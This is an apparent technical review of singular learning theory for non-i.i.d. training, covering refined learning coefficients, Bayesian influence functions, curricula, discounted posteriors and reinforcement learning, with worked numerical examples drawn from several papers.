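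Evaluating a model fitted in this way requires a criterion that allows different likelihoods for fitting and scoring. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) generalises WAIC to this case with a penalty based on a posterior covariance. Under mild conditions, the criterion is asymptotically unbiased for weighted inference in both regular and singular models, and it needs only one run of posterior sampling.

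### Measuring the same weights against one source

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define a data-refined LLC to measure how much of a network's present structure matters for another data source, rather than what the network would learn from that source. They keep the trained weights w* but compute the loss on data from a chosen distribution q′, both when they sample nearby weights and when they measure how much the loss rises. They can also vary the weights of one component and freeze the rest.

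Wang and colleagues studied transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads. Most of the others in that layer had memorised common groups of three or four tokens, which they call multigrams. When they used computer code as q′, varying the multigram heads affected the loss much less than varying the induction heads. This fits with how often code repeats names and syntax.

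The LLC estimates also distinguished the two induction heads, whose final values were nearly identical on the full training distribution but clearly different on code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and looked at which tokens' predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. This test doesn't depend on LLC estimates, so it is good evidence that the difference was real.

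In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer as q′, since such a model can predict only the simpler multigrams. From the middle of training on, the estimates on this text fell relative to those on the full training data, especially for the multigram heads in the first layer. They suspected that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer instead of predicting simple multigrams themselves. Further tests supported this for a second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, that head depended on first-layer heads for nested brackets, but hardly at all for unnested ones.

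The estimates are harder to interpret as learning coefficients. Suppose code makes up a fixed share of the training data and w* minimises the loss on every source. Then K_train is at least that share times K_code, so the exact λ for code can't exceed the λ for all the data. Yet Wang and colleagues estimated a higher value on code for the induction heads, as they had predicted. An estimate at high temperature can be higher on code because it responds to curvature. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used on Pythia, raising the curvature in one direction from 2 to 8 increases that direction's contribution to the estimate from 0.08 to 0.22.

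The trained weights also may not minimise the loss on q′, and then the exact definition may not apply. For a one-parameter loss (w − 0.2)² measured at w* = 0 with nβ = 30, the estimator without a localising term gives −0.7, but a learning coefficient can't be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the values are accurate for transformers, or that w* is a minimum of even the training loss. They rely instead on the ordering of the estimates, and the tests with disabled heads support this.

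### A programme for relating data to structure

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) propose a research programme around these questions. In their account, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the structures that form inside a network during training, and those structures determine how the network behaves on new data. They argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly work by changing the data distribution, so developers control the result only indirectly.

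Two networks can have the same training loss but behave differently elsewhere, as the bracket classifiers do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that even when the intended behaviour is the unique best solution, the posterior can still put more weight on a simpler solution with slightly higher loss at small sample sizes, as in the earlier examples. They worry that a network might settle on a simplification of human values in this way. They cite transformers that learn linear regression from examples as evidence that real training can resemble this. The transformers first approach a general solution with a low estimated LLC and later move to a memorising solution with a higher one.

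Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues divide the programme into learning to read and learning to write. Reading means identifying the structures in a trained network, for example with refined LLCs. Writing means choosing data that produce the desired structures, which *Patterning* later tested. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss the objections that trial and error may be enough for alignment and that a deep understanding may be out of reach. They reply to the first that engineers built steam engines by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary for safety. On the second, they concede that the understanding needed for safety may prove intractable.

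Most of the theory describes a posterior that weights all samples equally, which fits staged training poorly. Suppose a developer pretrains on 300 billion tokens and then fine-tunes on 100 million. Apart from complexity terms, the posterior would favor a change that lowers the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 nats per token only if it raised the pretraining loss by less than about 0.00003 nats per token. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, because gradient descent uses only the new data.

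### Discounting old data

One way to make the Bayesian theory sensitive to order is to give older samples less weight. Choose a discount ρ slightly below 1 and define the posterior after n samples as proportional to

φ(w) · Π_i p(X_i|w)^(ρ^(n−i)).

The newest sample has weight 1, the one before it has weight ρ, and so on. After a long time the weights add up to N = 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = 0.99 gives N = 100.

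With this discount, the order of 1,000 readings from A and 1,000 from B strongly affects the posterior. If A comes first, its readings have a total weight of only 0.004 at the end, and the posterior for a is almost uniform again. If B comes first, the same happens to the posterior for b. If the sources alternate, each keeps a weight of about 50.

With the discount, the loss in Watanabe's formulas becomes an average over recent data, so K, λ and the set of best parameters can change during training. The complexity penalty in the discounted free energy levels off at roughly λ log N once n is much larger than N. To keep an expansion in log n, N would have to grow with n. For example, N = √n would turn λ log N into (λ/2) log n.

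Third, the discounted free energy is no longer a forecaster's total loss, because each new sample also changes the weights of all the old ones. On a fixed source, the expected excess loss no longer tends to zero. In a regular, correct model with d parameters, it levels off at about d/(4N) per sample. In singular models, λ alone doesn't determine this level, for the same reason as with repeated epochs.

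For a coin with a constant but unknown heads probability and N = 1,000, the discounted posterior loses about 250 nats over a million tosses, compared with about 7 for the ordinary posterior. If the heads probability instead changes from 0.5 to 0.9 halfway through, the ordinary posterior loses about 100,000 nats because the old tosses keep pulling its forecasts toward 0.5. The discounted posterior adapts within a few thousand tosses and loses fewer than 500 nats.

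## Experiments on when training data arrive

A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of its data, but the result of gradient descent can. Each batch updates the weights that earlier batches produced, so order can change both how fast a network learns and its final weights. Gradient descent does not necessarily sample from the posterior, so only experiments can show whether quantities defined by the posterior predict anything about a training run.

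### Influence between training samples

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, study how extra weight on one training sample changes the loss on another at different points in training. Give each sample i a weight β_i, normally 1, so that the posterior is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−Σ β_i ℓ_i(w)),

where φ is the prior and ℓ_i(w) is the loss on sample i. When β_i rises, the posterior shifts toward weights that predict sample i well. The derivative of the posterior average of ℓ_j has two parts, −E[ℓ_i ℓ_j] from the exponential and E[ℓ_i]·E[ℓ_j] from the normalising constant. Together they form the Bayesian influence function,

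BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j),

where the covariance is over the posterior. A negative value means that extra weight on sample i lowers the loss on sample j. The susceptibilities that predict the effect of a new data mixture are derivatives of the same kind. The classical influence function instead needs the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which doesn't exist at a singular minimum.

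Influence can change abruptly when the posterior moves between two regions of parameter space, U and V. Let U have posterior probability π, and let Δ_i be the average of ℓ_i in U minus its average in V. Splitting each average by region gives

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = π·Cov_U(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) + (1−π)·Cov_V(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) + π(1−π)·Δ_i·Δ_j.

The first two terms are the within-phase part. The last term is the between-phase part, which is largest in magnitude when the regions are equally probable. It is positive if both samples have lower loss in the same region and negative if they have lower loss in different regions.

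Suppose the covariance is 0.01 within each region, so giving either sample more weight slightly lowers the loss on the other. Sample i's loss is 0.5 lower in V than in U, but sample j's is 0.4 higher. When one region holds 99% of the posterior, the influence is −0.008. When each holds half, the difference between the regions adds −0.05 to the covariance, making it −0.04. The influence is then +0.04, so giving sample i more weight raises the loss on sample j. In the earlier example of a phase transition near n = 1,460, this influence would be positive from about n = 1,110 to n = 1,790 and negative outside that range.

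Lee and colleagues sample only weights close to a training checkpoint, as in LLC estimation, so their estimates may miss this effect. If the samples never reach the second region, a peak in the estimated influence must have another cause.

### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues first test these predictions on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units. The network learns to map eight objects, such as dog, cat, sparrow and pine, to 15 features. Over 10,000 passes through the data, it learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

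Giving the dog more weight in training lowers the loss on the sparrow while the network learns to separate animals from plants, but raises it later, when the network learns to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaks as the network starts to learn each new distinction.

Lee and colleagues also derive the influence from the equations of gradient descent, which explain the peaks without using a posterior. Each distinction corresponds to a pattern whose strength in the network grows along an S-shaped curve. Suppose a pattern starts at a millionth of its final strength, and extra weight on a sample raises the final strength by 1%. The pattern is 1% stronger by the end of training, but halfway up the curve the gain is 3.7% of the final strength, because the network also learns a stronger pattern sooner.

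A leave-one-out test removed an object for the whole run and compared the losses on the others at every stage. The results resembled the estimated influence. However, the sampler settings for this comparison were chosen because they correlated best with the leave-one-out results, so the close match is partly due to selection.

A further experiment removed the dog for only 100 passes, with start times 200 passes apart. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000. These times match the extremes of the estimated influence. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. Lee and colleagues added up the loss differences only during the 100 passes, so the experiment measures an immediate effect. With enough further training on all eight objects, the network would fit every one exactly, and the differences would disappear.

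### Changing the weight of repeated phrases

The language-model experiments concern induction on repeated phrases in Pythia-14M. Influence between tokens in these phrases began to strengthen around training step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened. Influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but harmful later. These measurements covered 600 sequences of 55 tokens each and used correlations instead of covariances, because correlations were more stable.

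Lee and colleagues then trained their own 14-million-parameter model, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence on random sequences whose second half repeats the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed. It began to rise just after the heads' induction scores, which measure how strongly they continue repeated phrases, so it gave no early warning. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have, after training, matched changes in the LLC to known events, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

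The strongest evidence about timing comes from a model with 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window and otherwise trained as usual for 15,000 steps. They list six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

Without intervention, the induction score peaked around step 9,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed induction or prevented stable induction heads from forming. Extra weight in the window at step 2,000 had little effect, though the score stayed high for longer after its peak. In the windows at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score rose rapidly during the intervention. These results fit the unmodified run, in which influence between induction tokens was least favourable early on and improved fastest after step 2,000.

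Only two of the tests change the data over time:

| Test | Change to the data | Data change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence in the linear network | None | No |
| Leave-one-out retraining | One object missing throughout | No |
| Short removal | One object missing for 100 passes | Yes |
| Influence in the 14-million-parameter models | None | No |
| Extra weight on induction tokens | Fourfold weight for 500 steps | Yes |

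Each window has only one run, so the result needs repeating with other initial parameters. Wang and Murfet trained four models of the same size for each weighting and kept the weighting fixed throughout training. With a weight of four on a similar set of tokens, induction formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. It is therefore surprising that extra weight in the first 500 steps alone did harm. Either extra weight later in training more than makes up for the harm, or the result depends on the particular run.

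### Replacing a curriculum with a fixed mixture

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study a task that transformers failed to learn directly but could learn from a curriculum. The network has to give the final state of a semiautomaton, a machine that changes state according to each symbol it reads. Their main example adds numbers modulo n. If n is 7 and the machine starts at 0, reading 3, 5 and 6 takes it through states 3, 1 and 0, so the correct answer is 0.

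On sequences of 15 to 25 symbols, transformers trained only on the final state failed, while those trained to write out every intermediate state succeeded. The curriculum starts with all the intermediate states and removes them one at a time until the network has to answer directly. For 25 symbols, each of the 25 stages lasts 2,000 training steps, with 128 new sequences per step.

With three versions of the task (modulo 3, 5 and 7), removing states from the beginning worked in about a third of runs, while removing them from the end never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that removing states from the beginning keeps the hard calculation at one position in the sequence, whereas removing them from the end moves it at every stage. The two curricula also contain different examples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order.

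They then replaced the curriculum with a mixture of all its stages. At each step they picked a stage at random and added a token to each prompt to indicate the answer's length. With the same total number of samples, networks trained on this mixture also learned to answer directly.

The result was the same for parity, where the network has to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input positions is odd. In the example, the subset contains 12 of the 25 positions, and a tenth of the labels are flipped. During training, extra inputs give the parities of the first position in the subset, the first two, and so on, and the curriculum gradually replaces these hints with zeros. A small network failed without hints but succeeded with either the curriculum or a fixed mixture of its stages.

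Training without hints fails because gradient descent has trouble finding the right parity, not because the data contain too little information. With 10% noise, each label can carry about 0.53 bits, so roughly 50 labels are enough in principle to identify one of the 2^25 possible parities. A Bayesian learner would need little more than that, but the posterior doesn't describe the search that gradient descent has to carry out.

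Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a curriculum works for noiseless parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. At the start of phase t, the network already computes the parity of the first t − 1 hidden positions. The new target depends on only one more position, which that phase adds to the weights. The proof needs this order, because starting with the last phase would mean solving the original hard problem. In a mixture, gradient descent may find a similar order on its own, since the easy examples give it a useful signal first.

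Replacing the curriculum with a mixture makes the i.i.d. theory relevant again. Sequences in the same batch are dependent because they share a stage, but the batches are i.i.d., so one can treat each batch as a single sample. The mixture then has a fixed population loss and λ.

The two kinds of training still produce different networks. When the networks could write out the intermediate states, the mixture-trained one did better than the curriculum-trained one on inputs from a different distribution. The curriculum ends with direct answers only, so its network may have lost the ability to use the intermediate states. However, only the mixture runs included the length token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Adding the token to the curriculum runs too could isolate it.

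A mixture also needs suitable proportions. Suppose a network with a single weight a predicts a at input 1 and a² at input 2, and the correct output is 1 at both, so only a = 1 fits both. Gradient descent minimises the squared error in small steps from a = −0.5. If input 2 makes up 90% of the mixture, a settles at −0.94, with an average squared error of 0.39. A curriculum that starts with input 1 alone moves a to 1, where it stays in all later stages. A fixed mixture also moves a to 1 if input 2 makes up less than two thirds of it, because a = 1 is then the only minimum.

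### The LLC when data change

No published experiment appears to track the LLC through a curriculum, a change in the data mixture during training, or fine-tuning. The closest results come from Wang and Murfet's bracket classifiers, whose training data were changed once, before training began. On strings where the nesting and counting rules disagree, accuracy is near one for networks that check nesting and near zero for those that count.

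Wang and Murfet recomputed the LLC of 15 trained networks on two altered data sets. One set added strings that nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end. This raised the estimated LLC of networks that check nesting but hardly changed it for networks that count brackets. All 100 new networks trained on this set learned to count, and mean accuracy on strings that the two methods classify differently fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

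The other set added strings with nearly equal numbers of each bracket and was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC estimates fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. Mean accuracy still rose to 0.497, as one would expect if the difference between the two LLCs matters more than either value alone.

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, relate the local free energy before fine-tuning to the accuracy afterwards. They pretrained an image classifier on 64 classes with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, then fine-tuned it for 100 steps on 20 other classes. Networks with a lower estimated free energy on the pretraining data were generally more accurate after fine-tuning. The correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 with the full fine-tuning set and −0.89 with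 five images from each of five classes. Pretraining losses were often similar, so most of the difference in free energy presumably came from the complexity term.

Munn and Wei's theoretical explanation doesn't cover this experiment. It bounds the free energy per sample on the new data in terms of the pretraining loss and λ, but assumes that λ is no larger for the new data than for the old. It also assumes a finite limit on how much more probable any example is in the new data than in the old. They point out that pretraining on horses and fine-tuning on cars would violate this second assumption. By the same reasoning, so does this experiment, which pretrains on 64 classes and fine-tunes on 20 different ones.

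The definition of the LLC that Chen and Murfet use requires the weights to be near a minimum of the loss, but after a switch in the data they may not yet be near one for the new distribution. Experimenters would have to estimate the LLC on both distributions at every checkpoint and check that the sampler doesn't find much lower losses nearby.

### Early stopping or lasting dependence

In the linear network with eight objects, order matters only because training stops early, and all orders would lead to the same network if training continued on the full data. In the network with a single weight, order can have a lasting effect. If that network is trained only on input 2 at first, a moves to −1, and any amount of further training on the 90% mixture leaves it at −0.94. If the network is trained on input 1 first, a stays at 1.

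Experiments with realistic networks leave the question open. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested order while keeping the number of exposures to each example the same. People and small networks classified eight drawings of bugs, six of which follow a simple rule while two are exceptions. Over 240 trials, the share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50%, fell from 50% to 0, or stayed at 25%:

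| Share of exceptions | People who learned rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Falling | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues tuned the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy, but exceptions also benefited from the rising schedule in 34 of the 35 configurations they tried. To explain the benefit, they argue that learning the simple rule early suppresses the other features, which then produce only weak gradients. But weak gradients might delay learning without preventing it, and 240 trials are too few to tell.

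The schedules also differ in how recently the learner saw exceptions. If older trials count for less, with a total weight of 48 trials, exceptions make up 43% of the weighted data under the rising schedule, 25% under the constant one and 7% under the falling one. This difference alone would produce the same ranking in the networks, but it doesn't explain why people under the rising schedule also did better on examples that follow the rule.

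*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and shuffled orders for mathematics problems, using loss curves over 100 training steps. Runs this short can't show whether a difference between orders would last or is only a delay. Training loss is also a poor measure here, because it falls when the batches get easier even if the model doesn't improve.

In Lee and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model, some effects of the early windows lasted thousands of steps after the data had returned to normal. These effects are better evidence for lasting dependence, but those runs might still have formed induction heads after step 15,000.

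One could separate the two explanations by training networks on the same samples in different orders, then giving them all an identical final phase of shuffled data from the full mixture. Every run should start the final phase with the same learning rate and optimiser state, because a learning rate already close to zero would artificially preserve differences. Making this phase 1, 10 and 100 times as long as the ordered phase would show whether the gap between orders shrinks to zero or levels off. Training from several initialisations per order would show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

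The bracket task suits this experiment because both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss does little to push a network from one to the other. Half the runs could train on the nearly nested strings first and the other half could train on them last. With 100 runs per order, the difference between the two orders in the share of runs that learn nesting would have a standard error of at most about seven percentage points. Wang and Murfet used ten initialisations with ten random shuffles each, so comparing their results across shuffles would give a first estimate of how much ordinary variation in order matters. Estimating the LLC on the common mixture throughout the final phase would also show whether runs with equal loss remain in regions of different complexity.

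## Reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines which data it gets. The agent makes an observation, chooses an action, receives a reward and then makes a new observation that depends on the action. A policy gives the probability of each action after each observation. When the policy is a neural network, its weights w determine these probabilities. A trajectory is one complete episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The regret R(w) is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy with weights w.

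Reinforcement learning breaks both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. Observations within an episode depend on each other, because each action affects what the agent sees next. The distribution of trajectories also changes, because each update changes the policy that produces the next batch. Treating a whole episode as one sample solves the first problem, as it did for context windows, but not the second, so the window argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning. A planned curriculum also changes the distribution, but its schedule doesn't depend on what the learner has done.

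### Scoring one policy on another policy's data

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues extend Watanabe's free energy formula to reinforcement learning. They replace the negative log-likelihood of a sample with the regret g(τ) of a trajectory τ, which is the best expected return from the starting state minus the trajectory's actual return.

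If a policy with parameters v_i produced trajectory τ_i, then g(τ_i) measures how well v_i did. To score a different policy w on the same trajectory, Elliott and colleagues use importance weighting, the same remedy as for covariate shift:

R_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q(τ_i|w) / q(τ_i|v_i)] · g(τ_i),

where q(τ|w) is the probability that policy w produces τ. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, so computing it requires only the two policies' action probabilities. For any fixed choice of the v_i, the expected value of R_n(w) is R(w).

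The generalised posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nR_n(w)), and the free energy F_n is minus the log of its normalising constant. The quantity exp(−F_n) is no longer the probability of any data, so F_n is no longer a forecaster's total loss. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the inverse temperature by ten, but leaves λ unchanged.

For a small region around a local minimum w0 of the regret, the theorem gives

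F_n = nR_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where λ and m describe the volume of parameters whose regret is close to that of w0. As in supervised learning, a simple policy with high regret can have a lower free energy than a complex policy with low regret until n is large enough.

The proof requires a maximum episode length, a closed and bounded parameter set, and action probabilities that are analytic in w. The model must also contain an optimal policy, and no possible trajectory may have a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this last condition. Under these conditions, every term of R_n(w) is nonnegative, and near an optimal policy the terms all shrink together with their average, R(w). This makes the noise easier to control than the noise in the log-likelihood.

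Random rewards can make the formula fail in the same way as a tie between two equally good predictive distributions. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, so both are optimal. After 10,000 episodes divided evenly between them, chance alone typically makes their estimated total regrets differ by about 140, much more than log 10,000, which is about 9.2.

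Most neural network policies also don't meet the requirement that the policy be exactly optimal, because their softmax output gives every action a positive probability at any finite weights. If some actions are worse than others, the regret can approach zero but never reach it.

### A choice between two actions

The theorem allows the policies v_i to change over time, and Elliott and colleagues note that in practice they are earlier versions of the learner. But the proof treats the trajectories as independent, so the result applies to a sequence of policies fixed in advance, with only the scored parameter w free to vary. It doesn't cover policies chosen in response to earlier results. The proof also assumes that the v_i converge to a policy that is not optimal.

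A small example shows what can go wrong when the agent learns from its own data. The agent makes one choice per episode. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The policy chooses B with probability w, so its regret is R(w) = w. With a uniform prior on w between 0 and 1, the share of policies with regret below ε is ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

Each episode in which the agent chooses B adds w/v_i to the estimated total regret of w, and each episode in which it chooses A adds nothing. The total is wS, where S is the sum of 1/v_i over the episodes with B. The posterior is proportional to exp(−wS), and the free energy is about log S.

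Suppose a fixed policy with v = 1/2 collects the data. In 1,000 episodes it chooses B about 500 times, and each such choice adds 2 to S, so S averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. A fixed policy with v = 0.1 gives the same average and a standard deviation of 95. In both cases, the free energy is close to log 1,000 = 6.9, as the theorem predicts.

Now let the agent start at v = 1/2 and halve its probability of choosing B every time it chooses B. This rule keeps v close to the posterior mean of w, which is about 1/S. After 1,000 episodes, S still averages exactly 1,000, but its standard deviation is 707:

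| Times the agent chose B | S | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 510 | about 35% |
| 9 | 1,022 | about 41% |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 15% |

The estimated regret of every policy is therefore often about half or twice its true value, and more episodes don't reduce this relative error. As B becomes rarer, each choice of B gets a larger weight, so a single episode can double S at any stage.

The coefficient of log n does not change, because doubling S adds only log 2 to the free energy. But R_n(w) fails to converge to R(w), and that convergence corresponds to the first step of Watanabe's proofs.

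The failure comes from the growing weights rather than from dependence on earlier episodes. Given those episodes, each new term still has expected value R(w), so the errors are martingale differences. If the agent always kept at least a 10% chance of choosing B, the standard deviation of S after 1,000 episodes would be at most 95. If the policies also converged, a martingale central limit theorem could probably replace the one for independent terms. The published proof doesn't include this extension, and an agent that keeps choosing B 10% of the time never becomes optimal.

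### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on a simulated mouse in an 11×11 grid. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and reaching the cheese after T steps gives a return of γ^(T−1), with γ = 0.98 in the main experiment. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Each update used only trajectories from the current policy.

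Training typically went through three stages, and the estimated LLC rose from each stage to the next. These are averages over 25 runs:

| Stage | Behaviour | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply at each transition, while the total size of the weights grew steadily. In the middle stage, the mouse can miss the cheese because it heads for the corner. In a variant of this stage, 2a, it makes no detour for the cheese. Elliott and colleagues connect this behaviour to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

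The order of the estimates is more reliable than their size. The first version of the paper, with slightly different training settings, reported about 31, 107 and 562. The final estimates used nβ = 1,000, so a value of 329 means that the sampled weight changes raised regret by 0.33 on average. This is a large loss when returns lie between 0 and 1, and it raises the same doubt as the Pythia estimates did. A better policy can also lose more return, which could raise its estimate. A statistical test ruled out a linear relation between the LLC and regret, but a curved relation remains possible.

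Estimating the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner can remove the effect of differing regret, because stages 2b and 3 are both optimal in those episodes. The transition between them was still often visible as a spike or a change in slope, but these estimates varied much more within and between runs.

The experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but the timing doesn't fit a posterior that counts every trajectory. A formula fitted to the training runs puts the transition from stage 1 to stage 2b at about 990 gradient steps for these settings. With 9,600 parallel environments, training has by then used at least 9.5 million trajectories. Given the estimated LLCs, the posterior would switch then only if the two stages differed in regret by about 0.00017. The real difference is presumably far larger. If it were 0.05, the posterior would switch after about 19,000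 trajectories, or two gradient steps.

Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem. Like the Pythia estimates, their LLC estimates can't be used to test the sampling assumptions, because their sampler generates new trajectories from the perturbed policy at each step instead of reusing the training data.

### Curricula that respond to the learner

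In the grid experiment, the policy changed but the regret function stayed the same, because cheese positions always came from the same distribution. If a curriculum chooses new tasks based on the agent's performance, the average regret over tasks also changes. Importance weights can correct for a change of policy, but researchers still have to choose which distribution of tasks defines the regret.

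In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback in Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks. They trained agents for two billion steps, with five random seeds per setting. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts returns. Their main curriculum, Prioritized Level Replay, repeats tasks with high estimated learning potential, based partly on the critic's predictions. A poor critic can therefore affect which tasks the agent sees next.

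During long training runs, the weights grew, the critic got worse at ranking situations by their eventual return, and the network's internal representations became less varied. In the largest tasks, these changes accompanied weak performance. In the smallest tasks, extending training to five billion steps lowered the average return.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then limited the size of each weight in the critic after every update, and trained the critic to predict probabilities over 51 ranges of return instead of a single number. They kept the amount of experience and the rule for choosing tasks the same. Success rates and returns improved, mostly because of the limit on the weights, and on the smallest tasks returns kept rising up to five billion steps.

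The changes to the critic also altered the curriculum. Task priorities were lower and episodes were shorter, although the tasks had roughly the same physical complexity. Two learners under the same curriculum rule can therefore train on different distributions, so the rule alone doesn't define a population loss.

Some results suggest that adaptive curricula are only part of the problem, because the same changes to the critic also helped when tasks came from a fixed random generator and only the policy changed the data. In Small and Medium tasks, the improved agent's representations were, by one measure, less varied than the original agent's, so loss of variety doesn't by itself explain poor performance. The experiments cover one collection of environments and one training algorithm.

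Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not estimate learning coefficients or compare free energies, so their study does not test singular learning theory. But their results show that how a network learns can affect the data it later produces, and a posterior for a given data set leaves this process out.

### Before the theory can cover language models

Some of the theorem's conditions fit language models well. When a model writes an answer, each new state is the previous text plus the chosen token, so the transitions are deterministic. If a program checks the answer, the reward is deterministic too. Human ratings, unpredictable tool outputs and conversations with users can reintroduce the problem of lucky trajectories.

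Importance weights are unstable for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between two policies' probabilities for each token. Suppose the log of this ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 tokens, the log of the full weight has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the log of the full weight is roughly normal, a million weighted answers are only about as informative as 45 unweighted ones. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in the Kinetix experiments, limits the effect of such ratios, but its objective then differs from the R_n(w) in the theorem.

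A proof for language models would have to allow policies that respond to earlier answers and become nearly optimal. It would also need to account for pretraining, because reinforcement learning starts from pretrained weights and a broad prior does not reflect that starting point. A prior concentrated around those weights could reflect it, but its effect might outweigh the λ log n term at realistic sample sizes.

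The relation between the posterior and training also needs direct evidence. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes learning dynamics as less explored in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. One useful experiment would train pairs of small language models on the same prompts. The first model in each pair would learn from its own answers, and the second would learn from recordings of those answers, with importance weights. Both would get the same data, but only the first model's updates would affect the data that came later. Estimating the LLC at matched levels of regret would show whether this feedback changes which solutions the models reach.
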